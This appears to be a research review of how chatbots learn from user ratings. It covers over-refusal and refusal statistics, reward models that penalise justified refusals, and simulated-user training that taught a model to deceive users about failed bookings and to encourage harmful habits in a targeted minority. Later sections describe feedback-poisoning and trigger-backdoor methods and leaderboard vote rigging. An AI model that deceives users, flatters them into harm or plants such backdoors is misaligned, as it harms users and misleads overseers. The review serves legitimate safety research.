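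Participants distinguished justified refusals from mistaken ones, but a company still couldn't learn much from satisfaction scores. Direct refusals scored 2.4 out of 7 when justified and 1.7 when mistaken, and users could easily give either a thumbs-down. Participants assigned a malicious motive gave a full answer 5.4, so a company that followed their ratings would answer them. Ratings of ethical appropriateness separated the two kinds of refusal better than satisfaction ratings did, so a company might learn more by asking users whether a refusal was appropriate. But a man who really wants to get into his former wife's email has a reason to call the refusal inappropriate, unlike a participant paid to play his part.

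The gap may be larger in the experiment than in real use. Zheng and colleagues could not check whether participants stayed in their roles, and people with no stake in a malicious request are probably more forgiving of a refusal than people who want the result. The choice of requests could have the opposite effect, because a refusal to explain how vaccines work looks absurd whatever the motive. Users might see more difference between a refusal to write ransomware and a refusal to explain a blood test.

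The Arena votes serve as a check because the voters chose their own requests. Pasch ran every request that a model refused on ethical grounds through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags content such as violence, hate and help with crime. Refusals of flagged requests won 11% of their contests and lost 43%. Refusals of unflagged requests, which included jokes and questions about cheating in video games, won 7% and lost 55%.

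The flag is only a rough stand-in for a company's rules, which may allow a violent story that the tool flags or forbid a request that it misses. But suppose that every flagged request deserved a refusal and every unflagged one deserved an answer. Then 70% of the ethical refusals in the data were mistaken. Among those that lost the vote, the share is

(0.70 × 0.55) / (0.70 × 0.55 + 0.30 × 0.43) ≈ 0.75

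Mistaken refusals lost about 1.3 times as often as justified ones, so learning that a refusal lost raises the probability that it was mistaken from 70% to 75%. The ratio for thumbs-downs in the worked example was 1.5. Refusals of requests flagged as seeking help with illegal activity lost only 34% of the time, and mistaken refusals lost 1.6 times as often as those.

Even these modest differences may overstate voters' tolerance for justified refusals. When a request is obviously dangerous, the other chatbot is probably more likely to refuse too, and a voter who sees two refusals has little reason to prefer either. Refusals of requests about illegal activity ended in a tie 51% of the time, compared with 38% for refusals of unflagged requests.

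### What users do after a refusal

Researchers can also gauge users' reactions by whether they keep talking to the chatbot. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured this in two public collections of real conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer, adjusting for the request's content and apparent risk.

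Thirteen samples, each covering one model in one set of conversations, had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued the conversation by 3 to 17 percentage points. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. In the other six, including the one for OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, refusals had no clear effect.

People who send risky requests often stop early even when they get an answer, so simply comparing refused and answered users would have been badly misleading in some samples. For Koala, a small open model, refused users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue, but adjusting for this tendency cut the gap to 3 points, which could be chance. A company that didn't adjust could blame its refusals for losing users who would have left anyway.

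Continuing a conversation after a refusal isn't a sign of satisfaction either. In one sample of conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, users seemed about 8 percentage points more likely to continue after a refusal, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Blank messages, which make the model respond again and often got users the content it had just refused, made up 41% of all follow-ups to refusals. Of the rest, 78% repeated or escalated the refused request. About 17% used tactics meant to trick the model into breaking its rules, compared with about 5% of follow-ups to answers. A company that counted these conversations as successes would be including attempts to get around its rules.

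Kireyev did not sort the refusals into justified and mistaken ones. The method depends on requests that a model refuses one time and answers another, so in many of these cases one of the two responses probably broke the model's rules. The users' behaviour doesn't show which response it was.

### Who gives the ratings

None of these studies observed the people who press the thumbs buttons in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Morandi and Viswanathan estimate that users often rate no more than a few per cent of conversations, so the group may be small, but the estimate does not show who belongs to it.

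The people in the studies differ from ordinary users. Arena voters went to a website for comparing chatbots, and Pasch warns that they may not represent users in general, even if nobody rigs the votes. Kireyev studied only conversations in English and describes the users in the two log collections as leaning towards enthusiasts and testers. The experiments recruited only people in the United States. About 73% of participants in Nahar and colleagues' experiment used AI tools at least a few times a week, and 39% called their own AI expertise advanced. Such people might tolerate refusals better because they understand the reasons for them, or worse because they know that another chatbot would answer.

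The mix of users can change the result even when the model stays the same. A refusal by GPT-4o reduced continued conversation by 7.6 points in a sample of ordinary WildChat traffic, but by only 2.9 points in a sample with extra risky requests. Refusals may also affect who stays to give feedback. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) modelled votes from the Arena in *User preferences for large language model refusals* and found that stricter rules at the companies with the best models help weaker open-source models compete for risky requests. If people with risky requests move to more permissive chatbots, the strict company will receive fewer complaints about its justified refusals.

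A few persistent users can also have a large effect on the results. The GPT-3.5-turbo sample contained 29,936 risky conversations from 10,130 users. When Kireyev accounted for repeat users, the standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, grew more than sixfold. Similarly, ten thumbs-down ratings from one annoyed user are much weaker evidence than one from each of ten users.

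## What models learn when trained on user reactions

People rate justified refusals only slightly higher than mistaken ones, so a model that learns from their reactions may learn to avoid refusing at all. Several research teams have studied the effects of training models on real or simulated user reactions. They staged no attacks on the training, so most of the problems came from reactions that the researchers took at face value. The clearest result about refusals comes from a reward model whose behaviour depended on a few hundred labels out of 186,000.

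### Complaints about justified refusals

In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 186,000 user reactions from WildChat, one of the two collections of real conversations that Kireyev studied. They inferred each reaction from the user's next message rather than from thumbs ratings. In a first sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b classified about 82% as containing no feedback, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. The researchers read 200 of the messages and found the positive and negative labels mostly accurate. They also noticed a recurring problem, in which a user complained after a chatbot correctly refused a sensitive request and the complaint counted against the refusal.

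For the full dataset, gpt-oss-120b sorted the reactions into five levels, from outright rejection to explicit satisfaction. Peng and colleagues discarded the middle level, where the user's attitude was unclear, and numbered the other four from 1 to 4. Their reward model estimates how likely a response is to earn a label above 1, above 2 and above 3, and combines the three estimates:

score = 1 + P(label > 1) + P(label > 2) + P(label > 3)

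Suppose a chatbot refuses ten requests for ransomware. Nine of the users reject the refusal outright (label 1), and the tenth complains of an error (label 2). A reward model that has learned this pattern gives such refusals a score of 1.1, the average of the ten labels. This is close to the lowest possible score, although every refusal was right.

To prevent this, the researchers added a step called *refusal validation*. For each negative reaction, gpt-oss-120b checked whether the chatbot had refused and, if so, whether the request was harmful. If both were true, the complaint counted as unjustified. This step corrected about 572 labels, or roughly 0.3% of the dataset.

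Peng and colleagues then retrained their smaller reward model, which has 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), without this step. They tested both versions on RM-Bench, a set of paired responses in which one response is better. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the reward model scored the better response higher. Random guessing would get 50%.

| Type of request | Better response | With refusal validation | Without it |
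|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | Refusal | 90.4 | 28.5 |
| Normal | Helpful answer | 72.0 | 97.0 |
| General chat | Better answer | 79.3 | 80.0 |
| Mathematics | Better answer | 75.6 | 74.6 |
| Programming | Better answer | 65.8 | 64.8 |

Refusal validation hardly affected the results for chat, mathematics or programming, but it greatly changed those for refusals. The reward model gave the higher score to the wrong response in 71.5% of the sensitive pairs without this step and in 9.6% with it. However, mistakes on normal requests rose from 3% to 28%, and the researchers discuss only the improvement on sensitive pairs. Refusal validation therefore worked partly like lowering the threshold on a filter, but it did more than that, because the average accuracy on the two kinds of request rose from about 63% to 81%.

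Which version makes fewer mistakes depends on the mix of requests. If *s* is the share of sensitive pairs, the two versions make equally many mistakes when

71.5*s* + 3(1 − *s*) = 9.6*s* + 28(1 − *s*)

which gives *s* ≈ 0.29. Below that share, the version without refusal validation is right more often. Most chatbot requests are harmless, but a chatbot rarely considers refusing a request for a recipe, so the calculation matters mainly for borderline requests. A company would probably also count help with ransomware as a worse mistake than refusing to explain a blood test.

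### Why so few labels mattered

The most likely reason is that the data contained few refusals. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports that fewer than 1% of responses were refusals in samples of 1,000 from WildChat. If that also holds for the 186,000 responses behind the reward model, at most about 1,860 were refusals, and the 572 corrected labels made up at least 30% of the data that could teach the reward model about refusing. The other labels taught it about good and bad answers. A company could therefore collect a large amount of mostly accurate feedback and still get refusals badly wrong.

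Peng and colleagues describe their comparison in two ways that don't quite match. In one description, they trained the second version without the corrected examples, and in the other, they kept the complaints in as negative labels. If they removed the examples, the reward model learned to score refusals poorly even without those 572 complaints, and the corrected labels mattered because they gave it examples of good refusals. Either way, how it scored refusals depended on very little data.

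The exact figures are uncertain. The model trained without refusal validation preferred the correct refusal 28.5% of the time, but the rate was 39.7% when the cleaning step that finds hidden signs of satisfaction was removed as well. Removing more of the cleaning should not have helped, so the scores on sensitive requests probably vary for reasons the experiment did not isolate. All the data came from one collection, in English and Chinese, and the comparison covered only the 4-billion-parameter model.

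Another AI, gpt-oss-120b, also decided which refusals were justified. Its instructions listed illegal acts, violence, self-harm, sexual content, personal information and hate speech as examples of harmful or sensitive requests, but did not include any company's refusal policy. Such a policy might allow a worried parent to ask about the warning signs of self-harm. If gpt-oss-120b approved refusals of questions like that, it taught the reward model to favour mistaken refusals, which could explain some of the extra errors on normal requests. The researchers say that gpt-oss-120b identified justified refusals effectively, but they give no error rate. They also checked 100 examples from the finished dataset and saw little noise, but only 0.3% of the labels came from refusal validation, so a random sample of 100 would most likely contain none.

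The comparison tested a reward model, not a chatbot. Peng and colleagues also used their reward model to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta chatbot, whose average score across six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6. Those tests covered mathematics, general knowledge, following instructions and writing, but not refusals.

### What users complain about and what they praise

Most complaints in real conversations are not about refusals. Liu and colleagues compared 1,000 responses that drew complaints, 1,000 that drew praise and 1,000 chosen at random from each of two datasets, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Refusals made up about 2.5% of responses in LMSYS-Chat-1M, and their share did not differ meaningfully between the three groups. They conclude that users mostly complain about unsatisfactory answers.

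That seems to conflict with the low ratings refusals received in the Arena votes and the paid experiments. This may be partly because users who get a refusal can leave without typing anything. The samples were also too small to detect a modest difference. At a 2.5% refusal rate, 1,000 responses contain about 25 refusals, and chance could easily explain a gap between 25 and 37. Liu and colleagues also relied on GPT-4o-mini to find the complaints. In a test against fully labelled conversations, it chose correctly between praise, complaint and neither only 55% of the time.

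Praise may distort training more than complaints do. Requests that led to praise scored slightly higher on an automatic toxicity measure than randomly chosen ones. The researchers read examples and found that users tended to praise a chatbot for answering improper requests. In many of the praised conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, users were trying to get a chatbot to break its rules and encouraged it when it began to comply. Training that rewards whatever earns praise would reward harmful compliance in those conversations. Refusal validation would not catch this because it checks only complaints.

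Liu and colleagues also trained two small chatbots on unfiltered user reactions, teaching them to imitate responses that drew praise and avoid ones that drew complaints. On WildBench, a test built from difficult real requests, Vicuna-7B's score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 after training on LMSYS-Chat-1M reactions, and to 24.3 after training on WildChat reactions. Mistral-7B's score barely changed with LMSYS-Chat-1M but rose from −19.0 to 11.7 with WildChat. Peng and colleagues had better results after cleaning the data. Their 4-billion-parameter model scored 68.6% on the hardest part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can ignore style and pick the factually correct response. The best of eight conventional reward models, some of them far larger, scored 62.8%. This supports using feedback to judge answer quality, even if the same feedback is unreliable about refusals.

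### Hearts on Meta's chatbot

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a chatbot on the reactions of people using a real product, Meta AI. Users can attach a heart to a response, and about 0.1% of responses get one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million responses to predict which ones would get a heart. To give it enough examples of responses with hearts, they raised the share of those responses to 10% of the training data.

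The reward model sometimes gave valid refusals low scores. The dataset labeled every response without a heart as bad, whether it was a justified refusal, a dull answer or a wrong one, even if the user hadn't complained. Users rarely send a heart after a refusal, so justified refusals almost always got the bad label. Han and colleagues used a small classifier to find and remove examples that taught the wrong lesson about safety, but this reduced the bias only marginally. One possible reason is that removing examples doesn't show the reward model that a refusal can be a good response, though the researchers did not test this.

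They left the data mostly unfiltered and relied on other reward signals for safety. One signal predicted how helpful expert reviewers would judge a response to be, and another penalised unsafe responses. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The weight on hearts was 0 in the first version, 0.1 in the second and 0.3 in the third. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

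Hearts rose from about 100 per 100,000 responses to 110 with the smaller weight (9.7%) and 128 with the larger one (28%). Scores on the helpfulness signal fell by 4% and 16%, respectively. Scores on the safety signal also fell, by a similar amount in both versions, although Han and colleagues consider safety largely maintained. They don't report how often each version refused, so the fall in safety scores could reflect fewer justified refusals or some other change.

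The chatbot also learned to say goodbye. Users often send a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.7% without the hearts signal to 2.8% with the larger weight, and that version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Goodbyes were associated with hearts but did not improve the conversation. Refusals also have recognisable wording, such as an apology followed by "I can't help with that", so a reward model can similarly learn to give that wording lower scores without learning which refusals were justified.

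Han and colleagues also propose using the reward model to block the release of chatbot versions that users would like less, together with separate checks on safety and accuracy. Across ten earlier versions, its average score closely tracked the actual change in hearts, with a correlation of 0.95 out of a maximum of 1. Without the separate checks, a version that correctly refused more requests would be at a disadvantage, because the reward model sometimes marks down valid refusals.

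### Users who reward harmful answers

An earlier experiment shows how training on ratings can teach a chatbot to give some users harmful answers while treating everyone else properly. Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and trained it in rounds. In each round, the chatbot talked to users simulated by another language model, which also rated each conversation from 1 to 10. The researchers labeled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, then trained the chatbot on them with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, a method that needs only single responses marked good or bad. They repeated this with the updated chatbot until the ratings stopped improving.

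They used about 128,000 different opening situations in four settings.

| Setting | Simulated user | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants approval for a harmful habit, such as gambling or theft | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | To claim success or discourage the booking |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky, such as gambling | To play down the risks |
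| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | To agree, even with extreme opinions |

Before training, the chatbot behaved properly in almost every conversation outside the advice setting. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist considered selling medication from her workplace to pay for lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her to watch the stock records to avoid being noticed. Williams and colleagues measured harmful behaviour in general and did not count refusals, but an answer like this is harmful compliance under any ordinary refusal policy.

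At first, all the simulated users rewarded harmful answers. The researchers thought this unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value honest advice, so they repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Profiles described the users who rewarded harmful answers as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful answers, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving the rest sensible advice.

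The way the researchers selected examples helps explain how such a small group had so much influence. Only the top-rated 6.25% of conversations became thumbs-up examples, so the 2% could supply up to 32% of them if their ratings of harmful answers were the highest of all. Other users' ratings did not counteract this, because the chatbot could tell the groups apart by their profiles. Real thumbs ratings could magnify a minority's influence in the same way, since only a few per cent of conversations are rated.

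In a follow-up experiment, the user profiles didn't mention gullibility. Half of the users rewarded harmful answers, and their profiles differed from the others only in saying that the user liked red instead of blue. The chatbot still learned to treat the two groups differently, and did so faster than when the profiles described character. A company that tracks only its overall refusal rate could miss such a change, because the chatbot would still refuse almost everyone.

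### Why the fixes fell short

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing in data from two public collections of human judgements about safe and unsafe responses. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, harmful behaviour in the therapy setting hardly fell. But the trained models did better on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, so a company relying on those tests might have thought the problem was solved. Even without the added data, most of the harmful models scored about the same on these tests as the original chatbot, and when only 2% of users rewarded harmful answers, there was no difference.

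The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini as a filter to remove conversations in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully, whatever rating the user had given. The researchers tried four versions, including one that used the removed conversations as thumbs-down examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every case. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. GPT-4o-mini missed many of these cases, although its instructions said that hiding a booking error from the user was deceptive.

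Refusal validation had a much larger effect than any of these filters, but Peng and colleagues tested a finished reward model on a fixed set of responses. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot produced new responses in each round, and training reinforced whatever got past the filter and pleased the users. So a company that corrected its labels once could still see its chatbot gradually comply with more harmful requests later in training.

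### How far to trust simulated users

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their simulation are unrealistic. The booking tool always failed, and in the advice setting, simulated users who took the harmful step had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. The simulated users also rated every conversation. In the basic experiment, their ratings were the only signal, whereas OpenAI says it combines several.

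The researchers argue that this lack of realism matters less than it seems, because their result requires only a small minority of real users to reward harmful answers. Liu and colleagues found that people praise chatbots for answering improper requests, which suggests that such users exist. The goodbyes at Meta show that a chatbot trained on real reactions also learns tricks that earn approval, though much milder ones. Harmful behaviour also increased when Williams and colleagues repeated their training with three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, the largest with 27 billion parameters. These results date from 2024, and much larger current models may not respond in the same way.

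There is some evidence that training a model on simulated people's choices also makes its writing more appealing to real people. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to win over simulated customers, voters and social-media users. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, 20 simulated people chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the winner. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful. Real people then compared sales texts that one of the models wrote before and after training, and they chose the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%.

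It also increased false product claims, disinformation, inflammatory rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour in nine of ten comparisons. Many of the increases were small in absolute terms. In one model's sales texts, for example, misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. The exception was the other model's social-media posts, where disinformation fell. El and Zou did not test refusals, and preferring a livelier sales text is different from giving a refusal a thumbs-down, so their human check only partly supports using simulated users.

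### Why preference training favours agreement

Agreeing with a user's false belief and answering a forbidden request both please the person asking, and similar mathematics applies to both. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this form, training changes the probability of each possible response according to its reward *r*:

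new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β*r*)

Here ∝ means "in proportion to", and β is how strongly training favours high rewards. The researchers prove that a behaviour becomes more common exactly when responses that show it have a higher average value of e^(β*r*) than responses that don't. When β is small, comparing the average rewards is enough.

The proof covers any behaviour that a response either shows or doesn't show, so it also applies to harmful compliance. Suppose a chatbot answers 10% of requests for ransomware and refuses the rest, and the reward model scores every answer one point higher than every refusal. Training raises the share of answers to 23% with β = 1 and to 69% with β = 3. If the chatbot had started at 0.1%, the same training would raise the share to 0.3% with β = 1 and to 2% with β = 3. Training on ratings therefore reduces refusals fastest where the chatbot already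 refused inconsistently, which is most likely with borderline requests.

The bias in the reward comes from the people who supply the preferences. Shapira and colleagues show that a majority preference for agreement doesn't always produce a reward for it, because strong preferences count for more than weak ones. For each pair of an agreeing response and a correcting one, they take the natural logarithm of the odds that people prefer the agreeing one, and then average over all the pairs. Suppose 55% of people prefer the agreeing response in nine pairs out of ten, and only 5% prefer it in the tenth. The average is

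0.9 × ln(0.55/0.45) + 0.1 × ln(0.05/0.95) ≈ −0.11

This value is negative, so the reward model learns to favour correction, even though raters prefer agreement in nine pairs out of ten. In principle, strong approval of a few justified refusals could outweigh mild dislike of the rest. But that seems unlikely unless raters judge by the company's rules, because Arena voters hardly ever preferred an ethical refusal to an ordinary answer.

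To measure how common the bias is, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a previous one. For each question, they had a model write 64 responses endorsing the user's mistake and 64 correcting it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several responses to each of these questions and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy increased with the number of responses. On the remaining questions, the same procedure reduced sycophancy. Preference training can therefore reduce sycophancy as well as increase it, though a model fully trained on the reward was more sycophantic overall than it was before. The researchers also cite OpenAI's explanation of its withdrawn GPT-4o update as consistent with their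 account.

Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the bias is strongest when people rate responses to their own requests, because people tend to favour answers that match their beliefs. If so, training on thumbs ratings would produce more sycophantic models than training on the judgements of paid raters who see other people's requests, since users nearly always rate replies to their own messages. The same could apply to refusals.

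They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response endorses a false belief. They prove that a penalty of the right size stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. They did not test this, but cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. In the ransomware example, the right penalty for answering is one point, which cancels the reward model's preference and keeps the chatbot answering 10% of the requests, as it did before training. Applying the penalty requires reliably recognising which requests the chatbot should refuse, the same judgement that Peng and colleagues left to gpt-oss-120b.

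## Experiments in deliberate manipulation of feedback

In the previous experiments, models learned bad habits from reactions that nobody intended as an attack, but other researchers have studied deliberate feedback poisoning. In the study closest to ordinary chatbot use, an attacker who could only send messages and rate the replies made a small model more likely to endorse false claims and write insecure code. The effect was large in multiple-choice tests but mostly weak when the model wrote its own answers. None of the studies shows a campaign of ratings changing what a company's chatbot refuses.

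### An attacker who can only rate responses

Most research on data poisoning assumes the attacker can write some of the training data. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) limited the attacker to what an ordinary user can do, which is write prompts and mark responses good or bad. Because the model wrote every response, the attacker had to get it to state a false claim some of the time and then mark those responses good. The attack works only if the company later trains on rated conversations, which OpenAI and Anthropic reserve the right to do.

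The researchers mainly used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open 7-billion-parameter model, and checked their results on Qwen 2.5-7B, another model of the same size. Their standard training set had 2,000 rated responses, 200 from the attacker and the rest from a public collection of ordinary feedback. They trained the model with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, the method Williams and colleagues used. The attacker tried to teach the model claims about invented animals, false financial news such as a 9% one-day fall in US share prices, and a habit of writing code that skips a standard security check.

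To find the most this kind of training could teach, the researchers first gave the attacker direct access to the training data. The attacker could then pair any question with any response, which no ordinary user can do. The table compares the results after training.

| Attacker's access | What the attacker planted | Multiple choice | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access to training data | Invented animals | 97% | 93% |
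| Requests and ratings only | Invented animals | 51–65% | No clear effect |
| Requests and ratings only | False financial news | 81% | No clear effect |
| Requests and ratings only | Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

The multiple-choice tests measured how often the model picked the attacker's answer over a sound one. Before training, it picked the false claim about an invented animal 5% of the time. Ratings alone raised this to 51% with one style of request and 65% with another. For financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. It started higher because small models readily make up answers to vague financial questions.

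The model's general ability barely changed, so a company that tested only general ability would have missed the attack. With direct access, the model's score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge and reasoning, went from 63.2% to 62.9%. It stayed around 60% when the attacker could only rate responses.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

The attack on facts largely failed when the model was asked open questions, which are mostly what chatbot users ask. Hillel and colleagues tried training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 ratings, with the attacker supplying between 10% and 40% of them. When asked about an invented animal or the financial news, the model went back to the kind of answer it gave before training. In a preliminary test with 10,000 ratings, half of them from the attacker, it repeated the planted claims in 16% of its answers, but one attacker is very unlikely to supply half of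 a large company's ratings.

The exception was insecure code, which the model wrote in 60% of open-ended solutions after the standard 200 bad ratings. The multiple-choice figure for code, 53%, is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ratings can more easily push a model towards something it already knows how to do than teach it a fact that contradicts what it knows.

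Another experiment found a similar gap between preferring a response and writing it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes an attack that corrupted 10% of the response pairs used in training so that the model would criticise AI whenever the subject came up. The attack succeeded 30% of the time on a Pythia model and 7% on a Qwen model. The researchers also measured whether the models assigned a higher probability to the attacker's response than to the alternative, and concluded that this preference carried over only partly to what the models wrote. A multiple-choice test measures the preference, so it can make an attack look more successful than it would be in actual use.

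The effect of manipulated feedback also depends on the training method. The BenchDoor experiment used *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), which trains a chatbot directly on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. When Hillel and colleagues switched to DPO, they reported rates of only 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open-ended answers. They call these effects comparable to their main results, but 11% is far below 51%. An attacker who doesn't know which method a company uses would struggle to predict the result. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) adds that a false preference affects the trained model less directly and less predictably than a falsified numerical reward.

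### How many bad ratings it takes

Millions of honest ratings are more likely to protect a company against an attack that needs a certain share of the data than against one that needs a certain number of examples regardless of the dataset's size.

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) considered a dishonest worker among the people a company pays to compare chatbot responses. The worker writes harmful requests, adds a secret word to each, and marks the more harmful response as the better one. This is meant to create a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a user includes the secret word, or *trigger*. Anyone who knew the trigger could then get answers that the chatbot refuses to give everyone else.

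Rando and Tramèr simulated this by altering a public collection of about 42,500 comparisons. Changing 0.5% of them, or 212, was enough to mislead the reward model. When the trigger was present, its accuracy at scoring the harmless response above the harmful one fell from 75% to 44%. Without the trigger, its accuracy stayed normal. Getting the backdoor into the finished chatbot was much harder, taking about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Fewer were enough when the researchers trained for longer or limited the attack to one harmful subject. Part of the difficulty is that the attacker controls neither the responses nor their scores during reinforcement learning.

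Later experiments found that the number of bad examples can matter more than their share. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, planting documents in the training text that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. At every size, 100 documents were too few.

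Researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to refuse harmful requests, but mixed in examples that taught the models to comply when a trigger was present. The number of these examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Without the trigger, the Llama model kept refusing.

Hillel and colleagues found the same pattern with ratings. In the financial-news test, as few as 100 bad ratings had a measurable effect. When the researchers mixed those 100 with 10,000 ordinary ratings, the model still picked the false headline 73% of the time.

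The clean data in these experiments contained little about what the attacker was trying to change. Nobody else rated claims about the falling share prices or used the trigger. Souly and colleagues always included as many examples of proper refusals as bad examples, and the data they added beyond that was about harmless requests. Their result therefore shows that unrelated data doesn't dilute an attack, but not what would happen if a company added many more examples of the right behaviour on the same subject.

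Companies also train models in several stages, and a later stage can undo the damage from an earlier one. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. They first trained the models on example answers, including 4,500 refusals. Corrupting 90 of those refusals (2%) made the models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained a trigger. After further training on clean human preferences, compliance fell to nearly zero.

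In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, poisoning only the preferences worked fully under DPO once the attacker controlled 2% of the pairs, but failed even at 5% with a reward model and reinforcement learning. When the attacker had also corrupted the earlier example answers, clean preference training suppressed the backdoor without removing it, and poisoning the same 5% of pairs brought it back.

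That failure at 5% seems to conflict with Rando and Tramèr's result, because their attack also used a reward model and worked with about the same share of corrupted data. They had put corrupted data into the earlier stage as well, which would fit Sanderson and colleagues' explanation, but they say the attack works without this. The two teams used different models, so the experiments don't settle which result would hold for a commercial chatbot.

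### Rigging votes on public rankings

Chatbot Arena, the voting site whose data Pasch studied, turns votes into a public ranking of models. A high rank brings publicity, which gives developers a reason to cheat. Researchers have tested how easily someone could manipulate the ranking, using copies of past votes rather than the live site.

An attacker who wants to promote one model has to recognise its responses, because the site hides the models' names until after the vote. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) showed that simple software could do this with more than 95% accuracy. They then simulated false votes on top of 1.7 million real ones. Moving a highly ranked model by one place took fewer than 1,000 votes. Lifting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to fourth took 322, and lifting it to first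 took 3,127.

The attacker would need many more requests than votes, because the site chooses two models at random for each contest and most contests don't include the one the attacker wants to promote. Casting those 322 useful votes would take about 18,000 requests, and casting the 3,127 votes would take about 206,000.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that attackers can raise a model's ranking more efficiently by also voting in contests that don't include it. The ranking formula links all the models' scores, so a vote between two other models can move the attacker's model up or down. In an idealised simulation with 20,000 new votes, attackers who voted in every contest raised lower-ranked models by about ten places on average, compared with four for attackers who voted only in contests that included their own model.

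*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used a smaller set of about 100,000 votes. Gains of two or three places took fewer than 2% of the votes. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the total, so a ranking with 5 million votes is much harder to rig than one with 100,000. The other two studies suggest similar shares for small gains if every contest the attacker enters is counted, since 18,000 and 20,000 are both a little over 1% of 1.7 million.

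This differs from the backdoor experiments, where a larger training set gave little protection because almost nothing in the clean data contradicted the attacker. On a ranking, honest voters keep voting on the same models as the attacker, so their votes count against the false ones.

Fleisig and colleagues also showed that an attacker can rig a ranking without casting a false vote. If a model is unusually good at Hungarian, its supporters can ask all their questions in Hungarian and vote honestly for the better response. This raised one model from 33rd place to 18th. Choosing requests this way moved models up by as many as 15 places, sometimes with only 500 added votes. Developers could also enter copies of models that their own usually beats, and combining this with well-chosen requests moved one model up 45 places.

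### How well the defences worked

The teams tested several defences on the simulated rankings. Huang and colleagues estimated that an attack on a site with no protection would cost about $440, mostly to build the software that recognises models. Logins, per-account vote limits and CAPTCHAs all raise the cost. The real site already had some protections and was adding others when they published their results.

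Looking for unusual voting patterns worked against careless attackers. Huang and colleagues could detect an attacker who voted at random on the models he didn't care about, but not one who followed the public ranking when voting on them. Publishing a slightly falsified ranking would expose the second attacker, but it would also mislead its other readers. Min and colleagues found that an attacker who cast about 20% normal votes cut the detection rate to 20% and lost less than 15% of the gain. Their best strategies still gained at least six places when votes that contradicted past results were discarded.

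The usual ranking formula behaves like the Borda count. Fleisig and colleagues instead gave more weight to wins by highly ranked models. With this change, the largest gain from attacks that entered extra copies of a model fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

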